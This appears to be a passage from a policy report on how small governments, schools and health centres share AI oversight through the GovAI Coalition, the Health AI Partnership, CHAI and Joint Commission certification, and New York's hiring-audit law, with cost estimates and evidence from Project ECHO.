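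The fact sheet has been more useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor says that "mandatory human review" will catch bias, an agency can ask who does the review. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted that the questions were not a trap. The official and the vendor then worked together to improve the system. This is encouraging, but it depended on the official having the time and knowledge to ask more, and that official worked for a city of more than 750,000 people.

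Kuehnert and colleagues worked with GovAI's leaders and volunteered in the coalition, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. They still advised GovAI not to certify products based on fact sheets alone.

### Did it change what anyone bought?

No agency is known to have refused an AI product because its fact sheet was missing or poor. Some may well have done so quietly, since a city has little reason to announce what it didn't buy. GovAI could easily ask its members to report refusals, and a record of them would be one of the best ways to persuade vendors that the group is serious. GovAI's registry was designed to let agencies share their experience of vendors, so it may already offer a way to collect these reports.

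The fact sheet also cannot affect purchases that skip the usual process. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven cities and found that staff could get free or cheap AI tools without the checks that apply to larger purchases. City rules use price to decide which purchases get these checks, but the risk depends on what staff do with the tool. A free chatbot that drafts eviction letters to tenants may need more scrutiny than an expensive system for scheduling road repairs.

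Less is known about how small members use the templates. GovAI aimed for 100 agencies to adopt policies based on them by March 2025. In its August 2025 slides, it reported that members had done so but didn't give a number. Johnson and colleagues' sample leaned towards large cities, and the agencies that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed ranged from a city of over 20,000 people to a jurisdiction of more than five million.

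According to the slides, GovAI expects a small member to identify people for cybersecurity, law, purchasing and technology leadership, and to have one employee volunteer as the "AI expert", who can learn on the job. One person may fill several of these roles. That is realistic for a town hall with eight staff, but it can leave people checking their own decisions, as it can at the tiny aircraft operators.

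According to the GovAI Coalition's *Committees & Working Groups*, one committee gives agencies one-to-one support with their AI policies and procedures. To learn whether its templates work in small towns, GovAI could start by comparing members that used this support with similar members that only downloaded the templates.

The contract terms raise a similar question, because there is no public count of how many vendors have signed them unchanged. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, part of its guidance on buying AI, lists the GovAI agreement among its models but warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A small town that insists on all ten terms may lose the vendor. It might do better to keep the two or three it would enforce, such as the right to test the product and the right to leave if an update makes the product worse.

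### Who sets the agenda

Large members have more staff to send to meetings, so they tend to decide what a consortium works on. Sharma and Adler acknowledge that larger governments sometimes play an outsized role in GovAI. Its early board consisted of six sizeable cities, a state revenue department and a regional transit agency. But small places have had some influence through the working groups. Nederland, Colorado, with about 1,500 people, ran the group on uses of language models, and Lebanon, New Hampshire, with about 15,000, ran the group on adoption by small governments.

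A big city's agenda can sometimes help a small town. San José used its own data to improve a Vietnamese translation model by 5% to 10%, and a town with three Vietnamese-speaking families could benefit from that improvement without having the data to make it. Their interests diverge more over which products to examine. Large institutions will usually want the group to assess software from large vendors, while a village school may be more worried about a reading app from a company with 12 employees.

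The Dutch work has the same limit. In about 17 months, it covered one paid product, licensed for adult users. Microsoft says Copilot is the only AI product in the Netherlands with a full DPIA. The claim is self-serving and hard to verify, but if it is roughly right, most AI tools in Dutch schools have had no comparable scrutiny. A group could reserve part of its budget for products that small members choose, although it would have less leverage over a tiny vendor that can't afford to fix its product.

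### Who pays

Much of what a consortium achieves is available to people who didn't pay for it. De Ranitz wrote that Microsoft's changes would benefit all its commercial customers, so a Belgian company may have gained from the Dutch assessment without contributing anything. Anyone can download GovAI's templates. This benefits the public, but it makes raising money harder because each potential member can reasonably wait for others to do the work.

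In the earlier cost example, 100 clinics paid $2,000 each for their common work. If 60 drop out because they expect to read the result without paying, the remaining 40 have to pay $5,000 each. Some of those will also drop out, and the work may never happen even though it would have been worth $2,000 to every clinic. A compulsory membership fee or public funding would solve this. SURF and SLM could do the work partly because they were standing bodies with a mandate to deal with vendors and did not need to raise money for each assessment.

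Publishing only to paying members would bring in more money, but it would make the work less useful and harder for outsiders to check. A better compromise might be to publish the findings and charge for help applying them, since applying them is the part small organisations struggle to do alone.

Free-riding on the refusal itself may be more damaging. If 30 cities refuse to buy a useful tool until its vendor improves it, only they go without it in the meantime. The other cities can buy it now and still get the improved version later. Every city has a reason to let others do the refusing, and a vendor that understands this will wait. SURF's members had less reason to use Copilot anyway, because doing so against published advice would have been awkward to explain to a privacy regulator.

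GovAI has relied on volunteers and on San José, which supplied a team of five to run the coalition in its first months. The city was facing a $56 million deficit when its council voted in April 2026 to turn GovAI into an independent non-profit, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation is paying for the change. San José Spotlight reports that other foundations were interested but reluctant to donate while a government ran the coalition.

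The grant is about $167 for each of the 900 member agencies, which will not pay for much testing. An annual fee of $500 would raise $450,000 if every agency paid it, but the smallest towns, which have the most to gain from membership, might leave. Charging by population would reduce that risk, but it would also give the largest cities a stronger claim to choose the consortium's work.

GovAI instead plans to earn money from events, training and private sponsors. If the sponsors include AI vendors, the coalition will have the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. It now bars vendors from its procurement committee and from marketing their products in open meetings. Enforcing these rules doesn't put any income at risk while vendors contribute nothing, but the coalition may find it harder to enforce them against a company that has paid for the annual summit.

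Setting up the non-profit was expected to take about nine months, until around January 2027. Government Technology reports that no city will have a reserved seat on the board. The board will need to fund work that continues after the first announcement. SURF's second assessment found two problems that Microsoft considered solved, and its third came eight months later, long enough for the product to have changed again.

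## Do communities of practice change what small organisations do?

A Dutch college or a small American town can read its consortium's findings, but somebody on site still has to apply them. A community of practice is meant to help that person do so. The Health AI Partnership has tried this with five American health care organisations and reports good progress, though it has published little about whether care became safer. An older network for clinicians treating hepatitis C did measure patient outcomes.

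### What a meeting can add to a form

When a form asked how often an AI note-taker goes wrong with an interpreter in the room, the office manager wrote "low, according to the vendor". A reader with three minutes per form will probably let that pass. At a meeting, somebody from another health centre who has checked the AI's notes from 30 interpreted visits against the recordings might ask how the vendor knows. She could also explain how she got the recordings out of the system, which may be what the manager most needs to know.

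Colleagues can also spot a problem with a good idea. Center for Care Innovations' *Navigating the AI Landscape for the Safety Net* reports that the care provider WellPower got its vendor to redesign a note-taker to process speech in real time and store no recordings. Other clinics may well want the same, since it protects patients' privacy. But someone who has audited notes would point out that back-checks need recordings, so a clinic might ask to keep a small sample.

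*Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, an article about the Health AI Partnership, describes two situations in which communities of practice help. In the first, the best practice is clear but small organisations lack the experts to carry it out, as with rural hospitals that take advice from stroke centres. In the second, there is no agreed best practice, and members need to combine their experience to find one. Clinics that use AI face both situations. Statisticians know how to test a model that predicts missed appointments, but nobody has ten years' experience of how AI note-takers affect medical records.

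A case from Duke University's hospitals shows how useful other people's experience can be. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes a model for predicting sepsis in children. It did well on past records, including 6,545 visits more recent than its training data, with an AUC of 0.86. The team then ran a silent trial, in which a model scores current patients but staff do not see or act on the results. The team expected two alarms a day and got 30. The model raised an alarm for almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival. The team attributed this to label leakage, in which training data contain clues to the answer that the model won't have in real use.

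If a form had asked whether the team had tested the model on recent patients, the team could truthfully have answered yes. Someone who has been through that silent trial would tell a health centre to run one before any alarm reaches a nurse. A template can give the same advice, but an experienced colleague can also help work out why there are 30 alarms and what to do about them. A health centre could not match the 389 to 1,034 data checks that Duke ran for each of three models, but it could ask its vendor to run a tool silently for a few weeks, and then count the alarms.

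Communities of practice can also be hollowed out. Members may be too polite to question one another, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect, and organisers can report attendance as easily as completed forms. If 40 people listen on mute to a speaker each month, they may learn something, but nobody has looked at their clinics' answers.

### Five organisations and ten advisers

The Health AI Partnership began in 2021 and now has more than 35 member organisations, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026). The institute coordinates the partnership. From September 2024 to September 2025 it ran the Practice Network, a programme in which experienced organisations, called hubs, advised less experienced ones, called spokes. Each of the five spokes was adopting a particular kind of AI tool for the first time:

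| Location | Organisation | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flagstaff, Arizona | Health centre | AI note-taker |
| Cleveland, Texas | Health centre | AI note-taker |
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | Health centre | Epic's model for predicting missed appointments |
| San Diego, California | Health centre | Screening for eye damage caused by diabetes |
| Raleigh, North Carolina | Community hospital | Epic's second sepsis model |

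The programme had ten hubs besides the Duke institute, including hospital groups, an international law firm and a records vendor. Duke wrote each spoke a project plan based on eight decisions, from choosing a problem to updating or withdrawing the tool. Each spoke also had one-to-one mentoring, office hours with experts, and meetings with the other spokes. The programme was free to join, and philanthropists paid for it.

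By the end, three of the five spokes had piloted their tools, and the other two were preparing to do so before the end of 2025. The institute's 2026 report repeats that plan but does not record whether the last two pilots took place.

All five organisations decided to tell patients that they were using AI, and several used focus groups or surveys to learn what patients worried about. This is a change in practice, and it could make care safer because patients are more likely to question an odd sentence in their notes if they know that software drafted it. The hubs also helped the spokes choose measures of success, collect data from before the tool arrived and set up teams to oversee it.

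The published results include no error rate for any of the tools, and no example of a spoke that found a fault and got it fixed, or that tested its tool and rejected it. Perhaps all five spokes had chosen well. But if a programme counts pilots as its successes, a health centre that tests a bad tool and rejects it will look like a failure.

The network's designers seem to agree. In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of such programmes should look at safe and effective use, not just adoption. They expect some AI projects to fail, and want these programmes to help end spending on tools that create no value. By that standard, a well-founded decision to reject a tool would be one of the best results the network could report.

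The institute reports a survey in which organisations' knowledge of AI rose by 53% and 89% of "Spoke teams" rated their knowledge as medium or high. There were only five teams, and four out of five is 80%, so the 89% is presumably a share of the people who answered, which could be as few as eight out of nine. Self-rated knowledge is also a poor guide to whether people can test a model.

Balu and Hasan quote several satisfied participants in the partnership, including one who said "Our team has more confidence too." Confidence helps if the team has learned to find faults, but otherwise it may just lead the team to approve tools faster.

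The results so far come from the institute that ran the programme, so an independent evaluation would help. In October 2025 Gulamali and colleagues wrote that a rigorous one was under way, but it does not appear to have been published since.

Some of the advisers also had interests of their own. Epic held office hours on its free model-evaluation software and its support services, while two of the five spokes were adopting Epic's models. Including Epic makes sense because it knows those models better than anyone, but the spokes would still want somebody else to help them interpret a disappointing result.

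The Raleigh hospital could have made a particularly useful contribution by publishing the Epic sepsis model's accuracy and warning times there, along with the cut-off score it chose. Researchers had tested the same model at four large health systems, but their study gave no separate results for small hospitals. Hundreds of other community hospitals could have learned from Raleigh's results, although one hospital's results would not settle much.

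### A clinic where the Wi-Fi fails

The Flagstaff participant, North Country HealthCare, runs 13 primary care clinics and two mobile units for 55,000 people in rural northern Arizona, according to Healthcare Dive. It wanted a note-taker to make the work less exhausting for clinicians, who are hard to recruit there.

Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reports that the clinics then had trouble connecting to the internet almost every day. North Country learned that its vendor would stop supporting its version of the records system, and moving to a new one would take about a year. Its chief information officer and its compliance director both left after the programme began. When staff started writing rules for AI, they realised their general rules for handling data were not in good order, so they had to work on both at once.

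The cost of the note-taker had already made it hard to persuade North Country's leaders to take part, and then the organisation ran into financial trouble. Jennifer Cortes, the doctor who led the project, told Healthcare Dive, "We're missing even the basics". The pilot was delayed, and she told Fierce Healthcare she hoped to start it at one clinic in May.

Cortes later gave a more cheerful account in *The Little Clinic That Could*, a Health AI Partnership webinar about the pilot at North Country's clinic in Kingman. The announcement said the webinar would show how North Country had built its AI oversight from scratch and dealt with the technical problems, but it gave no figures for how well the note-taker worked.

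Small deployers are short of expertise, money and authority over vendors, and the network could do most about expertise. Cortes was grateful that its advisers could review documents while North Country had no compliance director. The network could do much less about money. Costs were a major barrier for all five spokes, and the hubs mainly helped them make a financial case for the tools. The network also could not give the spokes much authority over vendors, and the institute reports that weak bargaining power made the cost problem worse.

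North Country was also one of five applicants selected competitively, so it was probably keener and better prepared than the average applicant, let alone the average health centre. Many centres that never applied may have equally bad internet connections and nobody like Cortes.

Such a clinic still faces risks from AI even though it can't adopt any itself. Before the programme, many of North Country's clinicians were already using free tools, including ChatGPT, and learning from online tutorials. Cortes wanted an organised approach partly because she expected them to keep doing so whatever the organisation did.

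This complicates Gulamali and colleagues' argument that governments should build small providers' capacity before requiring local validation. Otherwise, they think, those providers will be unable to use AI and will fall further behind. They are right that requiring validation does not give providers the statisticians to do it. But some simple rules, such as keeping patients' details out of public chatbots, need to come before the help does, because clinicians can use a free chatbot today and a national support network could take years to reach them.

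### What hepatitis C patients can show

Project ECHO offers much better evidence that remote advice can change care. Sanjeev Arora, a liver specialist at the University of New Mexico, started it in 2003 to help rural clinicians treat complex diseases. *Project ECHO*, an article on using the same method for cervical cancer, explains that specialists and local clinicians meet regularly by video to discuss patients. The local clinician remains responsible for the patient's care, whereas in ordinary telemedicine the specialist takes it over. Local clinicians get advice from the specialists and from each other, and need less of it over time.

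*Outcomes of treatment for hepatitis C virus infection by primary care providers* (Arora, Thornton and colleagues, 2011) compared patients of these clinicians with patients at the university's hepatitis C clinic. None of the 407 patients had been treated for the infection before. The university clinic treated 146, and primary care clinicians at 21 ECHO sites in rural areas and prisons treated the other 261. The main measure was a sustained virologic response, meaning that tests still find no virus some time after treatment ends. Doctors regard this as a cure.

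Arora and colleagues report that 57.5% of patients at the university clinic had a sustained response. HCPLive describes the rate at the ECHO sites as similar. Serious adverse events affected 13.7% of patients at the university clinic and 6.9% at the ECHO sites.

With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference in cure rates is about ten percentage points, so the ECHO sites could have been somewhat better or worse than the specialists. The difference in adverse events is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is based on only about 20 patients at the clinic and 18 at the ECHO sites. The study also did not assign patients to sites at random, and the university may have treated people who were more likely to have complications, so the results do not establish that rural care was safer. Still, they give no sign that patients treated locally had worse outcomes.

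The study also had no group of rural clinicians without mentors, so it can't show how much of the result was due to mentoring. But many of these patients might otherwise have gone untreated. *Expanding Primary Care Capacity to Treat Hepatitis C Virus Infection* (Mitruka, Thornton and colleagues, 2014) estimated that only 11% of Americans with the infection were treated and 6% were cured, and named lack of expertise and limited access to specialists among the barriers.

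These results are far better evidence than a satisfaction survey because a blood test does not depend on whether the doctor liked the video calls. A clinician might feel well informed after every session and still get the dose wrong, or might have no time to follow a specialist's excellent advice. Either failure could show up in the patients' results but might well be missed by a survey of the clinicians. The British café owners who liked an official letter but could not remember receiving it show that people can approve of something that has little effect on them.

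A later study, *Association of the Extension for Community Healthcare Outcomes Project* (Tran, Feldman and colleagues, 2021), examined whether ECHO helped more patients get treatment at all, once doctors had better drugs that act directly on the virus. It covered 267,908 patients with hepatitis C. For every 100 additional clinicians who had attended an ECHO session, a patient's odds of receiving one of these drugs were 9% higher. If 20% of patients would have received one anyway, that would raise the share to about 21.4%.

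The gain is modest, but it would matter a good deal across a large population. Places where many clinicians sign up for training may already have been trying harder to treat the disease, so ECHO may not explain the whole gain. However, the association was stronger in areas with few specialists, which is where mentoring should make the most difference if it works.

This kind of network suits hepatitis C better than AI, because specialists already knew how to treat the disease and a test could show whether treatment had worked. The Practice Network's five organisations had four kinds of tool between them. A hospital with a sepsis model and a health centre with an eye scanner can share what they learn about contracts and patient consent, but neither can tell whether the other's error rate is unusual.

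A future group could come closer to ECHO by recruiting 40 health centres that are all adopting a note-taker. A random half would get mentors a year before the rest. Reviewers who don't know which centres have mentors could check 30 notes from each centre against the recordings. If 20% of notes had a serious error at the waiting centres and 10% at the mentored ones, a study of this size would probably detect the difference. The study could also record what each centre did about the errors it found.

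### How many advisers would 1,600 centres need?

Mark Sendak, then a leader of the Health AI Partnership, told Fierce Healthcare that the gap between his five organisations and the country's 1,600 community health centres kept him up at night. At five a year, the network would take 320 years to reach them all. Healthcare Innovation's *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers* gives a slightly lower count of 1,512 centres.

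The number of hubs needed depends heavily on how many centres each one can help. The pilot had two hubs for every centre they helped, and a national programme with that ratio would need 3,200 hubs. That figure is surely too high, since the pilot's ten hubs could probably have advised more than five centres. In the hepatitis C study, one university supported 21 sites.

The number of expert hours is harder to estimate, because the network has not published how many its hubs gave. Suppose each centre needs eight hours of expert time a month for a year, including preparation, or 96 hours in all. The total for 1,600 centres is then

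1,600 × 96 = 153,600 hours.

If a hub lends one person for one day a week, it contributes about 320 hours a year. The three approaches give very different answers:

| Assumption | Hubs to reach every centre in one year | Hubs if the work takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| Two hubs per centre, as in the pilot | 3,200 | 640 |
| 96 hours per centre, 320 hours per hub | 480 | 96 |
| One hub per 21 centres, as in the hepatitis C study | About 76 | About 15 |

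Fifteen hubs sounds feasible for a partnership with more than 35 members. But the last row is based on the assumption that AI advice is as easy to share as advice on one disease. If 21 centres share an hour of office time equally, each gets less than three minutes. ECHO's method gets around this because clinicians also learn from one another's patients. For AI, learning from one another's cases will work much better if the centres in a group use the same kind of tool.

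Paying for the hours looks easier than finding the hubs. A full-time adviser might spend 1,600 hours a year with centres, so providing 153,600 hours in one year would take 96 advisers. At $150 an hour, those hours would cost about $23 million, or $14,400 per centre. Spread over five years, the work would take about 19 advisers and cost $4.6 million a year.

That covers one year of help with one tool. If each centre then needed two hours a month to monitor the tool and deal with updates, the network would need another 24 advisers once everyone had joined, costing nearly $6 million a year. Each centre would also need to find staff time for the work, and these sums don't include replacing a records system or fixing the Wi-Fi.

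From 2010 the US federal government funded a similar effort, the Regional Extension Centers, to help small medical practices adopt electronic records. Gulamali and colleagues report that by 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted all or part of such a system, compared with 58% of those that did not take part. They take this as proof that money alone was not enough. Some of the gap probably arose because practices that wanted electronic records were more likely to ask for help. The figures also don't measure how well practices used the systems they adopted.

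Their evidence from telehealth is weaker. The share of physicians whose practices offered telehealth rose from 25% in 2018 to 74% in 2022, which they credit to a mix of support centres, infrastructure and payment changes. But the pandemic began in the middle of that period, and many practices would have had to offer remote appointments even without a support centre.

Existing networks could supply some of the hubs. The Mass League, which supports health centres in Massachusetts, has an AI strategy and an online community for sharing what members learn, as part of a federally funded programme. OCHIN (2026), a health technology network, describes helping one member, Signature Health, connect note-takers to its records system and passing on lessons from other members. These bodies already know their members, which would save time. But Iowa's association told CHAI that it lacked the capacity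 to keep up with AI, so some networks would first need advisers of their own.

Gulamali and colleagues also hope that spokes will become hubs once they have enough experience. If every centre that finished the programme could guide one new centre a year, the network would double every year and grow from five centres to more than 1,600 in nine years. If only one in five could, reaching 1,600 would take 32 years.

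The slower figure may be more accurate, because a health centre that has just lost its chief information officer cannot mentor another centre. A state association could instead employ a full-time adviser, who on the same assumptions could guide about 16 centres through their first year and would remain if one of them lost its staff.

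## What have shared AI templates and certificates achieved so far?

A mentor can help only a few clinics at a time, but a document can easily be shared with many. American hospitals now have shared guidance, playbooks and a certificate for using AI responsibly, and since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software. Both schemes have produced plenty of documents, but there is much less evidence that they led anyone to find a faulty product and act on it.

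### The laboratories that CHAI planned

The hospital scheme began with a plan to test products. At the end of 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* in the medical journal JAMA. They argued that the United States had no public way to evaluate health AI objectively, and proposed laboratories that would test models and share the results widely.

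CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 laboratories to open in 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. The laboratories would publish report cards in a public registry, showing among other things how well each model worked for small and underserved groups of patients. Small deployers can least afford to do this testing alone, and it is also the easiest work for them to share. A health centre choosing an AI note-taker, for example, could have looked up the results before calling a vendor.

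The plan soon ran into trouble. In September 2024 a senior health official announced that the government would launch a national network of such laboratories, and Anderson said he did not know what the announcement meant. The next month about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss the plan. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that attendees were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay for the tests and how poorly resourced organisations would get the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

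CHAI dropped the idea in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the group had expected doctors and nurses to want products tested before purchase, but they turned out to care more about monitoring afterwards. He said one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

A laboratory would not have solved that hospital's problem. But a health centre with two IT staff may never manage to test the product at all, and CHAI gave up the part of its plan that would probably have helped such a centre most.

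A smaller version started in May 2025, when CHAI certified a service run by BeeKeeperAI that tests vendors' heart failure models on data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The models run inside a secure system on records stripped of patients' identities. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the service could not provide local validation, so a hospital would still have to test the model on its own patients.

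CHAI then signed up other companies, most of which help hospitals keep track of AI tools they already use. In February 2026 it asked these partners to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. Its membership had grown from 1,500 organisations in March 2024 to 3,000 in June 2025, but membership is a poor measure of testing.

The American Heart Association is now working with Dandelion Health on a laboratory for models that predict heart disease and related conditions. Its narrower scope may help because one set of tests and patient records could serve many similar products.

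### Guidance for a clinic with a note-taker

CHAI next partnered with the Joint Commission, a non-profit that sets standards for health care and inspects organisations against them. Joint Commission (2025) says it evaluates more than 23,000 American health care organisations and programmes, so it could bring CHAI's advice to far more places than CHAI could alone.

The Joint Commission and CHAI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. It covers policies and oversight, privacy and openness with patients, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance is about how hospitals use AI and is not meant to show whether any product works.

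Some of the guidance would be useful to a health centre buying a note-taker. Following it, the centre would ask how the vendor tested the product and whether the vendor would validate it on a sample resembling the centre's own patients. Before signing the contract, the centre would also settle who will monitor the tool. The guidance lets small organisations use their existing safety and quality committees, and allows the vendor to do some of the monitoring.

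The advice on how often to check tools is more questionable. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions, but only periodic ones for tools that help with documentation. A busy clinic could easily put its AI note-taker in the second group. But the next doctor may rely on the note to choose a drug dose, so an omission can affect treatment as directly as a bad prediction. However, they also advise organisations to ask what could go wrong if a tool performs poorly, and a clinic that thinks carefully about this should conclude that its note-taker needs frequent checks.

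More detailed playbooks followed in June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that more than 100 health care organisations, including community health centres, helped develop them. The playbooks cover eight subjects, including AI policy, staffing and resources, risk assessments and the management of outside vendors. They contain tools and examples, which each organisation is supposed to interpret for its own setting.

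CHAI also has a "solution card", a standard summary that vendors can fill in about a product. CHAI says 36 health systems and AI partners back these cards. The cards might spare a clinic from writing its own questions, but each is still the vendor's account of its own product.

### What the surveyor looks at

The Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification a few days after the playbooks came out. The certificate covers an organisation's governance, data management, efforts to reduce risk and bias, monitoring, training, and openness with patients. It does not certify any AI product, so a certified hospital may still use a poor AI note-taker.

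Some of the evidence for certification consists of documents. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) gives examples such as written policies on permitted and prohibited uses, a plan for dealing with bias, and support for patient consent. A hospital could write most of this from a playbook in a few weeks.

The survey goes beyond that, however. Joel Klein is the chief digital and information officer of Hackensack Meridian Health, the first organisation to earn the certificate. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), he describes a method called a tracer, also used in ordinary Joint Commission hospital inspections. The surveyor picks an AI tool from the hospital's inventory and asks to see everything connected with it, including the contract, the data the hospital used to evaluate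 it, how the hospital rated its risk and how it introduced the tool.

The surveyor then talks to the people who use the tool to learn, according to Klein, whether they follow it slavishly, find it helpful or even know it exists. One emergency nurse said she treated its output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count.

These interviews are the most promising part of the survey. A doctor who signs every draft unread may admit it, or may be unable to say what mistakes the note-taker tends to make. But staff know why the surveyor has come and can describe good habits they don't have. Klein does not mention the surveyor repeating any of the hospital's tests or looking at logs of how long clinicians spent on each draft.

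The choice of tool matters too. At Hackensack Meridian, the surveyor chose a long, heavily negotiated contract with one of the organisation's largest corporate partners. Klein thought this was a good choice because it showed how the organisation handled a complex deal, but the tool involved was probably also one of the best documented on the list. A cheap scheduling tool that one department bought on its own might have been a harder test.

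Tracing more tools would help. Suppose a hospital has 50 AI tools and has properly evaluated only 30 of them. A surveyor who traces one at random has a 60% chance of picking a properly evaluated tool and seeing nothing wrong. If the surveyor traces three, the chance that all of them look fine falls to about 21%. But the surveyor can pick only from the inventory, which will not include a free chatbot that nurses use without telling anyone. Asking staff what else they use would uncover some of these unlisted tools.

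### Who has the certificate

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it had become the first health network to earn the certificate. It is the largest network in New Jersey, so its success is little evidence of whether a rural hospital could do the same. No other recipient, including any critical access hospital or health centre, seems to have been announced by early December 2026. But the certificate is only six months old, and others may be preparing for their surveys.

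Small organisations can apply for the Joint Commission's AI certificate. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it is open to any health care organisation, including those the Joint Commission does not accredit. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, reports that the certificate's designers want it to work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

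The Joint Commission does not appear to publish a price for it. Joint Commission's *Critical Access Hospital Accreditation Fact Sheet* lists a yearly charge and a separate survey visit fee for ordinary accreditation, but tells hospitals to get in touch for the amounts, so it offers little help with budgeting.

In the earlier cost example, a small clinic's own local testing cost $10,000. If a certificate costs about the same and the clinic can afford only one, it should choose the testing, since the certificate is supposed to show that such testing happens. Preparing for the survey would also take staff time, which might cost more than the certificate itself.

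Health centres may get more from CHAI's work with their national association. Fierce Healthcare reports plans for separate playbooks, training, and a certificate for vendors that want to sell to health centres. State associations and shared IT networks would be hubs that validate and monitor models for their members, and CHAI has discussed discounts with its member companies. The hubs are the most interesting plan because they would bring back some of the shared testing that CHAI dropped. All of this is still at the planning stage, and health centres have not reported any results.

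### Whose rules are they?

Supporters say common playbooks bring safeguards to clinics that have none. When the Joint Commission and CHAI announced their partnership, Anderson said it would help health care programmes use AI well whatever their location or resources. This is a reasonable hope, since even if a clinic mostly copies a playbook, its staff can find questions in it that they had never considered.

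Critics fear that CHAI's largest members will write rules that suit themselves. In June 2024 Republican members of Congress warned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against handing its work to groups like CHAI that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the head of the FDA, Marty Makary, went much further in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. It suggests that large hospitals and technology companies built CHAI, perhaps to undercut new competitors, and that the Biden administration gave it the power to regulate them. According to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, O'Neill also objected to companies feeling compelled to submit their work to competitors for analysis.

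Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, warned of a "regulatory cartel". CHAI replied that it had no regulatory role and that its work was voluntary, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the op-ed, but Anderson said no health care provider had left.

The claim that CHAI had the power to regulate is weak. Two federal officials sat on its board for a few months in 2024, but they had no vote, and the planned network of laboratories never opened. O'Neill himself told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority. The op-ed also doesn't name any start-up that CHAI kept out of the market.

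The worry about conflicts of interest is stronger. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some companies share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are not public, but if CHAI earns more when a partner sells more, it has a reason to scrutinize the partner's product less closely. A voluntary certificate could also become compulsory in practice if large customers demanded it, as they do with security reports.

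There is some evidence that large members influenced CHAI's direction. Anderson recalled a conversation with a very rich hospital about dropping the laboratories, although he said other providers raised similar concerns. But the rules don't look designed to shut out small clinics, because they let each organisation scale its oversight to its size. They may instead be too light, since a clinic can satisfy them without doing much.

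O'Neill and Makary were mainly defending start-ups that sell AI, whose interests may differ from those of a clinic that buys it. Independent testing takes a start-up's time and money, but it gives the clinic information that it cannot easily get elsewhere. The op-ed says the FDA will use AI to improve its monitoring of products already on sale, but many note-takers fall outside the FDA's authority. Without the laboratories, it is unclear who would test these note-takers for a small clinic.

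### New York's hiring law

New York City tried making independent audits compulsory. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen job applicants or assess employees for promotion. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. CIO Dive reports that the city set enforcement to begin on 5 July 2023.

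The main measure is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group, by sex, race or ethnicity, and divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a rough warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

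Under the city's final rule, an auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, which lets a vendor arrange one audit for many customers. But an employer may rely on other employers' records only if it has given the auditor records from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool before. If there are too few real records for a meaningful result, the auditor may use test data, and the published summary must explain why and say where the data came from.

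Requiring employers to contribute is sensible, but the result may still not hold for every employer. Suppose ten employers each use the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. At nine of them, it selects 30% of both groups. At the tenth, it selects 30% of men but only 15% of women, perhaps because that employer uses different settings.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
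| Each of nine employers | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| The tenth employer | 30% | 15% | 0.50 |
| All ten together | 30% | 28.5% | 0.95 |

The tenth employer can publish the 0.95 ratio because it has contributed its records. An auditor who already has everyone's records could calculate a separate ratio for each employer with little extra work, and would spot the problem immediately.

A dental practice with 40 applicants would contribute only 0.2% of the records in this pool, so the overall ratio would barely change whatever the tool did there. The practice would also have too few applicants to calculate a reliable ratio of its own. A pooled audit can help the practice learn whether the product tends to be biased elsewhere, but someone there would still need to look at whom the tool rejected.

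The rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not specify whether the audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring process around it, how the auditor gets access to the tool, or how to interpret the evidence. Two competent auditors could therefore assess the same product quite differently.

### How few employers published an audit

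For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, from under 5% of the employers, and 13 notices. Employers for which they found no audit report did not necessarily break the law.

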